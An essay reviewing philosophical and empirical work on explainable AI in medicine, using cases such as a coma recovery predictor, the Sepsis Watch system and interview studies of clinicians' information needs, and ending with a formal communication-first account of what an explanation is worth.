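- **Complexity:** the model has too many interacting parts for anyone to reason about in the time available.
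- **Semantic mapping:** people cannot translate the model's variables into concepts they use.
- **Domain knowledge:** people can make the translation but do not know how those concepts bear on their question.

Removing complexity may not be enough. The traffic-jam predictor has a very simple rule, but the engineer lacks a semantic mapping when the pixels are scattered over several cameras, and lacks domain knowledge when they show a distant car park.

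A general introduction to machine learning can help people who lack technical literacy, and a simplified version of a model can help when the original is too complex for people to follow. Domain knowledge is harder to supply because sometimes nobody has it.

The coma model does well on most of the list. Song and colleagues published their method, the formula is short, and neuroscientists recognise the inputs. The daughter may not know what "functional connectivity" means, but a doctor can tell her. Domain knowledge is missing, and how much this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model.

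### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson consider the model highly explainable to researchers who study disorders of consciousness. These researchers need to compare its correlations with earlier findings and work out what they imply, as Song and colleagues did with the two opposed networks. Gaps in knowledge do little harm here and may even be welcome. For example, another input is the connection between an area in the brain's auditory network and one in its visual network. Song and colleagues don't offer a comparable explanation in their discussion of why it should predict recovery, but researchers can investigate this question. If they insisted that every input fit existing knowledge, they would miss discoveries, although a correlation that fitted nothing they knew would be hard to interpret.

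The manager at the second hospital needs to infer whether the model will work on her patients. Nyrup and Robinson assume that these patients differ from those in the study, for instance in age or income, and that she must decide before anyone has tested the model on them. The brain measurements may depend on more than the injury. They cite studies that link activity in the default mode network to childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and meditation experience. If some of these are more common among her patients than in the study, the predictions could be wrong for many of them, or for a group so small that the errors would barely affect the overall accuracy.

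Neuroscientists do not know enough about what produces the correlations to say whether this would happen. The manager knows what the inputs stand for, so she can at least list the risks and ask about them. Nyrup and Robinson therefore call the model partly explainable for this purpose.

The Guangzhou results show how easily a summary figure could mislead her. Lack of oxygen had caused 16 of the 24 cases there, compared with 7 of 25 in the Beijing test group, and a quarter of the Guangzhou patients recovered, while about half did in Beijing. The model's accuracy was the same in both places, but a third of the recoveries it predicted in Guangzhou did not happen. Anyone who knew only that the model was "88% accurate at two hospitals" would expect a prediction of recovery to be equally trustworthy at both. Song and colleagues warned that hospitals would need to calibrate for differences in scanners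 and patient care.

The doctor at the bedside has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Suppose the model predicts no recovery, but a blood test finds an enzyme that is more common in patients who recover. Write $R$ for recovery, $M$ for the model's prediction and $B$ for the blood result. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of recovery are then

$$\frac{P(R \mid M, B)}{P(\neg R \mid M, B)} = \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(\neg R \mid M)} \times \frac{P(B \mid R, M)}{P(B \mid \neg R, M)}$$

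The first fraction on the right gives the odds before the blood test. In the Beijing test group, 2 of the 14 patients with this prediction recovered, so the odds are 2 to 12. The second fraction compares how often the blood test is positive in patients who recover and in patients who do not, among patients with the same prediction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the test is positive in 60% of all patients who recover and 20% of those who do not. If the enzyme comes from a process unrelated to the model's inputs, the second fraction is 60/20, or 3. The odds of recovery then triple to 6 to 12, and the chance rises from 14% to 33%. If the enzyme is only a by-product of the brain activity that the model already measures, the second fraction is close to 1 and the chance stays near 14%.

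The doctor cannot tell which figure is right by studying the model, however simple it is, because she needs to know where the enzyme comes from. In principle she could collect data on patients who have had both tests. But ten positive-or-negative tests have 1,024 possible combinations, and Song and colleagues had 112 patients in total. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is not fully explainable for clinical reasoning either.

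Even a list of inputs helps a little. A doctor who knows that the model uses age will not lower her estimate a second time because the patient is old. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) gives the opposite example of an AI system that judges from images alone whether an ovarian cyst is malignant. The doctor needs to know that the system ignored the patient's age and family history so that she can take them into account herself.

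### A warning that comes without reasons

Some of the skill of weighing a model's output comes only with practice. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate this with Sepsis Watch, a system that warns of sepsis, an abnormal response to infection that can lead to organ failure. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box* how they developed the system at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, where about one in five admitted patients develops sepsis and about one in ten of these dies there.

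Every hour, a neural network estimates the probability that each patient in the emergency department will soon meet the criteria for sepsis. If the risk score is above 60%, the patient appears in red on a tablet. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team then telephones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. Only about 20% of the warnings at this threshold are correct, so the call gives the doctor a reason to look at the patient again, but the score alone is not enough reason to start treatment.

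Sendak and colleagues made no deliberate attempt to explain the scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, researchers do not fully understand how it develops, and US regulations promote the same treatment whatever the cause. Instead of explanations, the team worked with clinicians to produce a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", similar to a medicine label. It covers the model's inputs, the tests of its accuracy and the decisions it is meant to support. The team also used the sheet to warn against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and stated that the model gives no rationale for high scores.

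According to Nyrup and Robinson, the clinicians wanted to know the model's inputs, how the team had validated it and what decisions it was for, but were not interested in what had caused the sepsis. This would confirm the pragmatic criterion, since the three facts they wanted all bear on what a clinician should do with a warning. However, Sendak and colleagues mainly document what they themselves chose to provide, and clinicians may have wanted more.

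Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight nurses who worked with Sepsis Watch. Some of the doctors said they needed to know why and how the model had made a prediction. They asked the nurses why the model had rated a patient high-risk when he did not look septic, and the nurses could not say.

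One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. If that impression was right, some warnings only reflected her own suspicion, and she should have given them little extra weight. The enzyme test raised the same problem. A list of inputs might alert her to the possibility, but only an explanation of the individual score could show whether it had happened with a particular patient.

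The nurses did much of the explaining. Before calling the doctor, they made a habit of reading the patient's record so that they could present the whole case and answer the doctor's questions. The design team had not planned this. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs need not be explainable but that clinical decisions still need reasons, and that connecting the two takes a great deal of work. In terms of Nyrup and Robinson's four questions, the nurse is the explainer and mostly explains the patient's condition.

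### Can testing replace explanation?

Sepsis Watch raises an awkward question for the pragmatic criterion, which is whether staff need explanations at all. If the goal is successful action, a hospital might do better to test a model thoroughly and tell its staff when to rely on it, without offering any explanations.

The philosopher Alex John London, quoted at length in *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022), makes the general case for putting testing first. He argues that medical knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, so using an opaque model is not very different from much of what doctors already do. The history of medicine supports him. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that doctors used aspirin and statins before they understood how these drugs benefit patients, and Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add the examples of general anaesthesia and common antidepressants.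 London argues that patients suffer when people care more about how a treatment works than about carefully testing whether it works. He also objects to a blanket preference for explainable models, because a hospital that chose a simpler but less accurate model would misdiagnose more patients.

Simple models are not always much worse, though. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes a sepsis model that used only six variables to screen every inpatient at a 255-bed hospital. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would give the patient with sepsis the higher risk about 85% of the time. The Duke model would do so 88% of the time in one test and 94% in another, but the hospitals and patients differed, so the gap between the models is uncertain.

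The argument from medicines succeeds against anyone who demands to know a model's inner workings before using it, but it gives no reason to withhold other information. A doctor who prescribes aspirin without knowing its mechanism still knows the dose, the likely benefit and which patients should avoid it. She can draw the inferences she needs for her purpose, which is all the pragmatic criterion requires. London therefore disagrees with Nyrup and Robinson less than it seems.

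Counting test results in this way means that Nyrup and Robinson's definition measures whether people are well enough informed for a purpose, and "explainability" is a slightly misleading name for that.

The disagreement is more serious when a model is used on new patients or in a new place. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, which holds that justification matters more than explanation, accepts that knowing how something works helps people predict when it will work. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system that detected an eye disease from photographs with about 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Its developers had trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system often could not read them, which made extra work for the nurses.

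London could fairly answer that the remedy is more testing, this time in the clinics. How practical that is depends on the disease. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes an evaluation of Sepsis Watch at a second health system, using records of 205,005 patient encounters in four emergency departments. The model's predictions cover the next four hours, so a hospital can quickly find out whether they were right. In Guangzhou, researchers took more than three years to scan the 24 patients in the coma study, then had to wait at least another year for each result. Nyrup and Robinson assume that the manager must decide without local tests, which seems artificial for sepsis but fairly realistic for coma. Until the coma results arrive, she has to rely on reasoning about what could make the model fail.

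An accurate system may also fail to improve the decisions of the people who use it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who worked without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed, but nobody has studied the reasons, and poor training or the number of false alarms could also account for the result.

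*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* claims that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This preference would matter because a less accurate system that clinicians are willing to use may do more good than an accurate one they ignore. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a black box and justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations also make clinicians more accurate.

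A hospital can also test the model and its staff together. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a different sepsis model. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. The study compared care with and without the model, so it does not show whether better explanations would have saved more patients, or whether any were necessary.

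### Explaining the institution behind the model

Theunissen and Browning think both sides of this debate overlook what clinicians need, which is an "institutional explanation" of why they should rely on the system in practice. Clinicians often cannot use the scores that feature attribution methods produce, and they cannot judge from an accuracy figure whether a system suits their own patients. An institutional explanation covers what the developers were trying to achieve, what they assumed, how clinicians took part in the design, how the system performed on site and who will keep checking it. The "Model Facts" sheet contains much of this information.

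Their main example is a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It assigned patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, which doctors found absurd, since pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. London pointed out that the prediction was correct. Hospitals treat these patients so aggressively that fewer of them die. A feature attribution would have identified asthma as the reason for the low score, which is what puzzled the doctors. An accuracy figure would not have helped either, because they had misunderstood what the network was predicting. They needed to know that it predicted the risk of death under the care each kind of patient normally receives.

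The misunderstanding could have cost lives, because, as Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues note, the developers wanted the predictions to inform decisions about whom to admit to hospital, and the network would have recommended sending vulnerable patients home. London would allow people to use a model only for tasks on which they have tested it. That is sensible, but someone must first notice that predicting deaths under normal care and deciding who needs care are different tasks. Theunissen and Browning probably underrate feature attribution here. A score that singled out asthma could not have explained asthma's role in the prediction, but it could have led a doctor to ask about it.

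An institutional explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and the original reasons for relying on the algorithm no longer held. Theunissen and Browning therefore want developers to say when they will audit a system again. The Duke team's sheet contains a simpler safeguard, an instruction to stop using the model if staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates.

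Theunissen and Browning want clinicians to learn why they should trust the company and its engineers, but a company asked for such reasons may answer with marketing. They compare this trust with patients' trust in surgeons, but patients' trust depends on licensing boards, professional codes and oversight by other doctors, which surgeons do not control. The useful parts of an institutional explanation are those that an outsider can check. For example, a hospital can act on the statement that nobody has evaluated the model in intensive care, but "We worked closely with clinicians" is too vague to check.

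Theunissen and Browning also tell of a woman who had her cancer removed after gruelling chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to accept. They could not tell her how the developers had trained the system, for which cancers it was most reliable or when anyone had last evaluated it. This is a single anecdote that the philosophers heard through a friend, but it shows that the burden falls on the patient when doctors have only a prediction to pass on. The woman had to decide whether a lower risk was worth more weeks of misery without knowing how far to trust the prediction.

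## Asking doctors and teachers what they need to know

Doctors can only tell patients what they know about a system, so what patients learn largely depends on what its developers tell doctors. Mansi and colleagues asked nine doctors and five teachers what information they would want from an AI system and what they would do with it. The aim was to let developers state in advance which action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether it does.

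### Two imagined decisions

The doctors imagined that they and other doctors were treating a patient at a large hospital, with help from a system that recommends drug doses. The teachers imagined deciding with other school staff which level of computer science course a student should take, with help from a system that recommends one. Participants first described their goals and the people they might need to talk to. Then they saw a picture of a realistic screen (a mock patient record, for the doctors) and thought aloud about how they would use it. The buttons did nothing, so participants said what they would expect to happen. Interviews lasted 72 minutes on average.

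Mansi and colleagues used scenarios because people who don't know the technical vocabulary can still say what they want to do in a familiar situation. For example, a doctor who has never heard of a model's parameters can ask whether the system considered drugs that would be dangerous for this patient.

Two of the researchers then labelled what participants said, starting from the participants' own words and revising the labels until they agreed on them. One labelled all 737 quotations and the other relabelled 160 of them. Their agreement was 83.5% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. They applied the labels fairly consistently, but other researchers might have come up with different ones.

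The result is a catalogue of 12 kinds of information. In the drug scenario, they correspond to questions like these, several of which come from the interviews:

| Kind of information | What a doctor might ask |
|---|---|
| User variables | Which of this patient's data affected the dose? |
| Alternative outcomes | What would the dose be if her blood test were normal? |
| Model specification | What kind of model is this, and how accurate is it? |
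| Creators' assumptions | Did the developers assume that I treat patients the way I do? |
| Data sourcing and use | Do the data come from one hospital or the whole country? |
| Cross-references | What do the practice guidelines recommend? |
| Qualifications | Did a pharmacist help to build this? |
| Other users' experiences | Have other doctors rejected this dose, and why? |
| Relationships with other users | Will my choice counteract what a colleague is doing? |
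| Pathways for support | If I report an error, how soon will someone reply? |
| Consequences for the user | What could happen to me if I rely on this? |
| Consequences for others | Can the patient afford this drug? |

The catalogue links each kind of information to actions from a list of 60. Thirteen are interactions with the system, such as correcting an error in the record. Seventeen are external actions, such as consulting a colleague or giving up on the system. The other 30 are "mental state actions", such as comparing the recommendation with what one already knows.

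Participants mentioned cross-references more than any other kind of information. Doctors wanted research papers and guidelines next to the recommended dose, and teachers wanted state standards, so they could check the output against sources they trusted. XAI researchers had largely overlooked this kind of information. *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023) built an earlier framework from surveys of the field and found such outside knowledge in at most two of them. That framework contained only 6 external actions.

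### From information to action to test

A developer uses the catalogue by writing down what she expects people to do and then checking whether they do it. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with a third field, child welfare, where a real system helps workers identify children who may be at risk of violence.

Suppose the developer shows a risk score for each case. She expects workers to "change a decision about an action", which the catalogue defines as doing something different from what one was going to do, including acting when one was going to do nothing. She then checks whether seeing the score changes which cases workers investigate. If it does so for only a few workers, she may learn from interviews that they want to talk a case over with someone first, which the catalogue calls "consult another person about a decision". She might then also show how co-workers decided similar cases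 and how experienced those co-workers were, and test again.

Mansi and colleagues describe this test but did not run it. It would improve on asking workers whether they liked the explanation, because it could show that the developer was wrong. But a score that sent workers to the wrong families would also change their decisions. The pragmatic criterion requires *valuable* actions, so the developer would have to find out whether the new decisions were better, which she can't learn from the catalogue.

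### What fourteen interviews can show

Fourteen participants are enough to reveal kinds of information that researchers had neglected, but far too few to show how common each need is. The researchers recruited them through online messages, their own contacts and referrals from earlier participants. All five teachers taught computer science, and three taught AI, so a history teacher might want quite different information. Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative, but the limitations they state are about the scenarios, the variety of participants' experience and the focus on written explanations, not the number of people interviewed.

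The frequencies are especially easy to misread. The researchers counted 2,190 mental state actions, 270 external actions and 200 interactions with the system. Since there were only 737 quotations, they must have counted many of them several times. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided each category, and they used 30 labels for mental state actions alone. The counts therefore don't show that doctors think about an explanation ten times as often as they do anything else with it.

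Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, with no patient waiting. A doctor who says they would read the guidelines, message a colleague and check where the data came from may do none of this when the ward is full. The staff whom other researchers interviewed about Sepsis Watch, by contrast, could describe real warnings about real patients. The picture on the screen probably influenced participants' answers too. It included a search bar that linked to research papers and teaching standards, which may partly explain why cross-references came top.

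Counting a change of belief as an action is defensible. When the interviewers asked one doctor what she would do with information about the model's variables, she said she would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." Mansi and Riedl had argued in 2023 that such changes matter because they affect what people do later. Deciding whether to keep using a system, for instance, is a mental act that can lead to both clicks and acts in the outside world. Many of the mental state actions are also inferences, such as working out which outcomes are possible, and the pragmatic criterion already covers inferences.

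Mental state actions also include "emote or feel things about the system", and an inference counts whether or not it is correct. One teacher said that a high accuracy figure would motivate people to use the information. Another saw 95% and wondered what would happen to the other 5%. Both reactions are mental state actions, but only the second teacher had started to think about when the system might be wrong. If any increase in trust counts as success, a developer could succeed by making a bad system look good. It would be better to count a change of belief only when the new belief is correct, or at least better supported than the old one.

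A more basic gap is that no patients or students took part, although they have to live with the decisions in both scenarios. Their needs appear only as professionals see them, so the catalogue is best read as a list of what some professionals want. One doctor wanted drug costs next to the recommendation so that she could judge whether the patient could keep paying, but the patient might care more about whether the drug will cause too much drowsiness to drive. A student placed in the lower course might want to know what she would have to learn to move up.

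### Specifying what one person needs

A list of what people may want isn't enough to work out what a particular doctor needs when she is about to prescribe. Suppose the system recommends 300 mg of gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, when she would have given 600 mg. It recommends the lower dose because a blood test showed that the patient's kidneys were removing the drug slowly. The doctor doesn't know that the test is a week old and that the kidneys have since recovered.

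One approach starts from people's roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six: creators build or own the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions informed by it, decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train it, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. As an operator, the doctor has to make sure the system has the right data, so she should see the date of the blood test. As an executor, she wants to choose well. The patient, a decision-subject, may want reasons so that she can challenge the doctor's choice.

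Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes over these roles and matches each to a type of question. He borrows the questions from the vision scientist David Marr:

- **What** does the system do? The answer describes which outputs it produces for which inputs.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer relates its behaviour to something in the world, such as the fact that weak kidneys remove gabapentin slowly.
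- **How** does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output.
- **Where** does it do it? The answer identifies the hardware.

Zednik thinks operators mostly need answers to what-questions and creators need answers to how- and where-questions. Executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects need to know why. So for many people, making a system transparent means looking at the world instead of into the machine, a consequence he calls surprising. His example, probably apocryphal, is a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones correctly in photographs, but did so by the weather, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day.

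The two accounts differ on how much it matters whether a patient counts as an executor or a decision-subject. When a system gives medical advice, Tomsett and colleagues list both the doctor and the patient as executors, but call this debatable because the doctor is responsible for the treatment while the patient ultimately decides whether to have it. They think executors need help making a good decision, and a good decision may depend on how the patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. The distinction hardly matters on Zednik's account, since executors and decision-subjects both ask why-questions.

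Roles are also a crude guide to what someone needs at a given moment. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for being too coarse, conflating what people know with what they need, and treating roles as fairly static. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) makes a related objection to Zednik, that the same person may need different explanations. He wants developers to specify a topic (what to explain), a stakeholder (to whom) and a goal (why) before choosing an instrument (a method of explanation). He argues that they ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the end they have specified.

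When the doctor is writing tonight's prescription, her topic is a single recommendation, and a counterfactual explanation may be enough, such as "with normal kidney function, the recommended dose would have been 600 mg". Next week she may be deciding whether to keep using the system for patients with kidney disease. Her role is the same, but her topic is now the model's behaviour across many patients, and a counterfactual about one of them is little help. Buchholz is right that this difference matters, but his principle is only that developers should use what works. They still need evidence about what does, which tests of the kind Mansi and colleagues propose could provide.

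Two doctors with the same role, topic and goal may still need different explanations. Besold and Uckelman count a reason as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. "It reflects light of a certain wavelength" may explain in a physics class why a car is red, but it is useless to someone who has no concept of wavelengths. Similarly, "reduced kidney function" explains the low gabapentin dose to a pharmacist at once, but a new resident may not know that the kidneys remove the drug. Buchholz could describe the resident and the pharmacist as different stakeholders. Besold and Uckelman go further and conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, and that no single answer from a system is guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone.

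That claim seems too strong. It implies that a catalogue can suggest what to offer but can never settle what a person needs, yet a senior doctor can often tell that a resident has misunderstood, even when the resident is satisfied. Besold and Uckelman also require that an explanation satisfy the user, meaning that she feels her search for one has succeeded. But a doctor who learns that the system relied on a week-old test has good reason to keep asking questions, and it would be odd to hold that against the explanation.

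Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, specify needs by the abilities a person should have. They describe six groups, which tend to become more demanding:

- **Recognising** what an output means, for instance that "300" is a single dose in milligrams and not the total for the day.
- **Assessing** whether the output is adequate.
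- **Predicting** what the system will recommend for another patient.
- **Intervening**, by changing the inputs or the system itself to get a certain result.
- **Explaining** what led to the output.
- **Designing** a system that meets given requirements.

An explanation should provide the abilities its purpose requires, and more abilities are not always better. The doctor mainly needs to assess the dose and to intervene by entering a new test result, but she does not need to design anything. Researchers can test most of these abilities, and some have. In one study that Speith and colleagues cite, participants had to choose between several equally accurate models that used different strategies. In others, participants had to predict a model's output for cases they had not seen.

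### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the screen shows "Low dose recommended because of reduced kidney function." This answers Zednik's why-question by connecting the output to a medical regularity. It also explains a single recommendation, which is Buchholz's topic. It may satisfy the doctor's curiosity, as Besold and Uckelman require, and it is close to the truth, since the system did rely on a result that showed weak kidneys. But the doctor then prescribes 300 mg to a patient who needs more. The message fails by Speith and colleagues' standard because it did not enable her to recognise a bad recommendation.

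Defenders of the other accounts could reply that she asked the wrong question or had the wrong topic. As an operator, they could say, she should also have asked a what-question, and a list of inputs with their dates would have shown her the mistake. But she would have had to suspect a problem before she knew to ask. A test of ability doesn't depend on the doctor or the developer thinking of the right question. A researcher can give doctors a mix of good and bad recommendations and count how many bad ones they catch.

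The accounts also differ in how they handle information that is not about the model. One doctor told Mansi and colleagues that she would think differently about a recommended drug if a pain specialist had rejected it than if a third-year resident had. Zednik's questions and Buchholz's topics concern aspects of the system, so neither scheme has an obvious place for this. Speith and colleagues' approach can include it, since knowing who rejected the drug may help the doctor assess the recommendation. The interview study's catalogue also lists "Understand the data that influence the output" as an action, which anyone can claim to have taken. Speith and colleagues' approach adds a way to check that claim, by asking what a person who had understood would be able to do.

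### Whose purposes count

Each account describes how to serve a purpose once someone has chosen it. Choosing the purpose is harder when people want incompatible things. A hospital may want doctors to accept recommended doses quickly, because uniform dosing is cheaper and easier to supervise. The patient may want less pain, or the option to refuse. A message that made every doctor accept every dose would serve the hospital well but might harm the patient.

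Buchholz takes the goal as given. If the goal is acceptance, then by his principle one ought to use whatever produces it. He says this "ought" is not moral, but the hospital still needs a moral reason for choosing one goal over another. Besold and Uckelman leave the purpose to the person who asks, which helps patients who ask, but not those who don't know that an AI system was involved. Mansi and colleagues partly chose the purpose when they decided whom to interview.

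Speith and colleagues start from social aims such as fairness and separate knowing whether an aim has been met from meeting it. In their example, a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. A rejected applicant needs to assess whether characteristics such as her sex influenced the result. An auditor also needs to predict that the system will stay fair, and a developer who finds that it is unfair needs to be able to change it. The example shows that several people can have legitimate needs that serve one aim, but it doesn't help when aims conflict.

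Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that people affected by a decision can have goals that conflict with those of the people who make it. They also mention a respectable reason for withholding information, which is that people who know how a system works might game it. For example, a hospital might fear that patients who knew the dosing rule would exaggerate their pain. Privacy can be another reason, since the doctor would like to know about earlier patients similar to the one she is treating, but those patients may not want her to see their records.

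Deciding who the executor is therefore has moral consequences. If the patient has the right to refuse treatment, she is making a decision too, and an explanation that only helps the doctor is incomplete. The hospital may add its own purposes, and it may sometimes have good reasons to limit what it discloses, but it shouldn't be able to replace her purpose with one it finds more convenient. This means testing an explanation separately against each purpose, because an average could hide that it works for the hospital but fails the patient.

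People without a good explanation may also make up their own. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) discusses online platforms that use AI to moderate content and are vague about how. It interprets users' explanations as attempts to deal with the contradictions this vagueness creates. On this view, either developers or users can start an explanation, so the institution does not fully control which purposes people pursue.

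### Explanation as an exchange

That analysis uses Activity Theory, a framework from Soviet psychology for studying people's activities along with their tools and their social and historical circumstances. Nyrup and colleagues draw on the same theory in their 2026 revision of Explanatory Pragmatism. Nyrup and Robinson had described explanation as a one-way transfer of information, and the revision treats it as an interaction. On this view, the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness.

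Nyrup and colleagues apply the revised framework to three cases: feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching about AI. The cases are meant to connect researchers in XAI and in AI literacy, who have similar concerns about informed use but often work separately. In the drug scenario, a feature attribution might give kidney function a score of −0.4, which is useful only if the doctor can follow it up, for instance by opening the test result. A better interface might let her enter a new result and watch the dose change. In a training session, residents might try invented patients until they could predict what the system would recommend. Under the revised framework, all three are ways of explaining the same system, and a hospital could compare them, whereas only the score looks like an explanation on the older view.

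The change also makes it less important to specify every need in advance. The doctor may first wonder why the dose is low, discover the old blood test, and then want to know how to correct it and whether a colleague has already relied on it. She could not have listed these needs beforehand, because each depends on the answer to the one before. Similarly, participants interviewed by Mansi and colleagues kept comparing the system's recommendations with other sources they trusted. A catalogue can help a developer make such information available, but the doctor will decide in what order she needs it.

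Explanations are harder to evaluate when each one is a whole exchange between a doctor, a screen and a pharmacist. A researcher can show the same message to a hundred doctors and count their mistakes, but no two exchanges are alike, and a failure may be due to the software, the staffing or the time of night. It also matters who counts as a participant, because a doctor and a pharmacist may have an exchange that suits both their goals and still give the patient a drug that she would have refused.

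## Calculating what an explanation is worth

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, uses an example to calculate how much an explanation is worth to the person who asks for it. A house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, so he asks Alice why the house caught fire.

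Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely. Replacing the roof has a reward of 0 in every case, while the reward for keeping it depends on what caused the fire:

| Cause of the fire | Replace the roof | Keep the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Thatch alone | 0 | −1 |
| Drought alone | 0 | 1 |
| Thatch and drought together | 0 | −1 |
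| Either would have been enough | 0 | −1 |

Before Alice answers, Bob's expected reward for keeping the roof is (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4, or −0.5. If she says "because the roof was thatched", she rules out drought alone, and his expected reward for keeping the roof falls to −1.

Alice's answer strengthens Bob's reason to replace the roof, but he already had reason enough. If he always chose the action with the highest expected reward, he would replace the roof with or without her answer, so the answer would be worth nothing. Harding and colleagues get a positive value because in their model, people can choose imperfectly. Bob takes an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the action's expected reward and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, Alice's answer reduces the chance that he keeps the roof from 38% to 27%. If the fire really needed both thatch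 and drought, his average reward rises from −0.38 to −0.27, so the answer is worth about 0.11.

The general formula for the goodness of an explanation $m$ is

$$\text{Goodness}(m, w) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a, w) \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a, w)$$

Here $w$ is the way the world really is, $R(a, w)$ is the reward for action $a$ in that world, $\pi(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener takes action $a$ after hearing explanation $m$, and $\pi(a)$ is that probability without an explanation. A negative result means the speaker should have said nothing.

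Harding and colleagues mostly assume that people choose perfectly. On that assumption, an explanation is worth something only if it changes what a person does, so Alice's explanation in the roof example is worth zero. It can be worth more if Bob starts with different beliefs. Suppose he is 70% sure that drought alone was to blame and gives each other possibility 10%. His expected reward for keeping the roof is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so he keeps it. Alice's answer makes him replace it, which raises his reward from −1 to 0 if the fire needed both causes.

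Two true answers can contain the same amount of information and have opposite effects on a decision. Alice could also have said "because of the drought". If both causes were necessary, this answer is just as true, and it also rules out one of the four possibilities. But if Bob takes it at face value, his expected reward for keeping the roof rises from −0.5 to about −0.33. With $\beta = 1$, he becomes more likely to keep the roof, and his average reward falls from −0.38 to −0.42.

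### What the listener reads into an answer

In the full model, the listener also considers why the speaker chose those words. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she, with time to mention only one cause, says "because you were late". If the birthday had mattered too, she would have mentioned it instead, because Bob could not have guessed that it mattered. He can now apologise for being late without reminding Charlie of the birthday, so Alice has helped him by repeating something he already knew.

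This works only if the speaker knows the facts and wants to help, as Harding and colleagues assume throughout. Software that explains a model's output often meets neither condition. When a screen shows "Low dose recommended because of reduced kidney function", a doctor may assume the kidney test is recent because there is no warning. A colleague would have told her the test was a week old, but the program may have no rule for mentioning dates.

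### Listeners with no particular decision in view

People often ask why something happened when they have no decision to make, and when they do have one, the speaker may not know what it is. For these cases, Harding and colleagues define a "manipulation game", which represents a general interest in controlling events. The listener picks one factor to change, such as the roof or the drought. He scores in each possible circumstance where changing that factor would change whether there is a fire, with circumstances weighted by their probability. An explanation is good if it helps him pick a factor that lets him score often. This is a precise version of Woodward's idea that explanations help people control things.

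The best answer in this game depends on how common each cause is. Suppose 20% of houses have thatched roofs and 60% of summers have a drought. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only in a drought (60%) and ending the drought makes a difference only to thatched houses (20%), so Alice should mention the thatch. If either cause is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (40%) and ending the drought makes a difference only to houses without thatch (80%), so she should mention the drought. Psychologists have found that people also tend to cite the unusual cause when both are necessary and the usual one when either is enough.

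But the game gives points for ending a drought, which Bob cannot do. An explanation of a refused loan could similarly score well by citing the applicant's age. To represent what a person can control, the game would have to include only the factors she can change.

### Why "because" must report a cause

Harding and colleagues require an explanation to state a cause as well as be useful. Without the causal requirement, "Tiles are half price this month" could explain the fire, since it might help Bob decide more than anything about thatch. The requirement comes from the meaning of "because". On their account, "the house caught fire because the roof was thatched" is true only if the thatch was one of the causes. Usefulness then determines which of the true causal statements is best. The causal requirement also excludes the birth control pills and the flagpole's shadow, since neither causes what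 it was supposed to explain.

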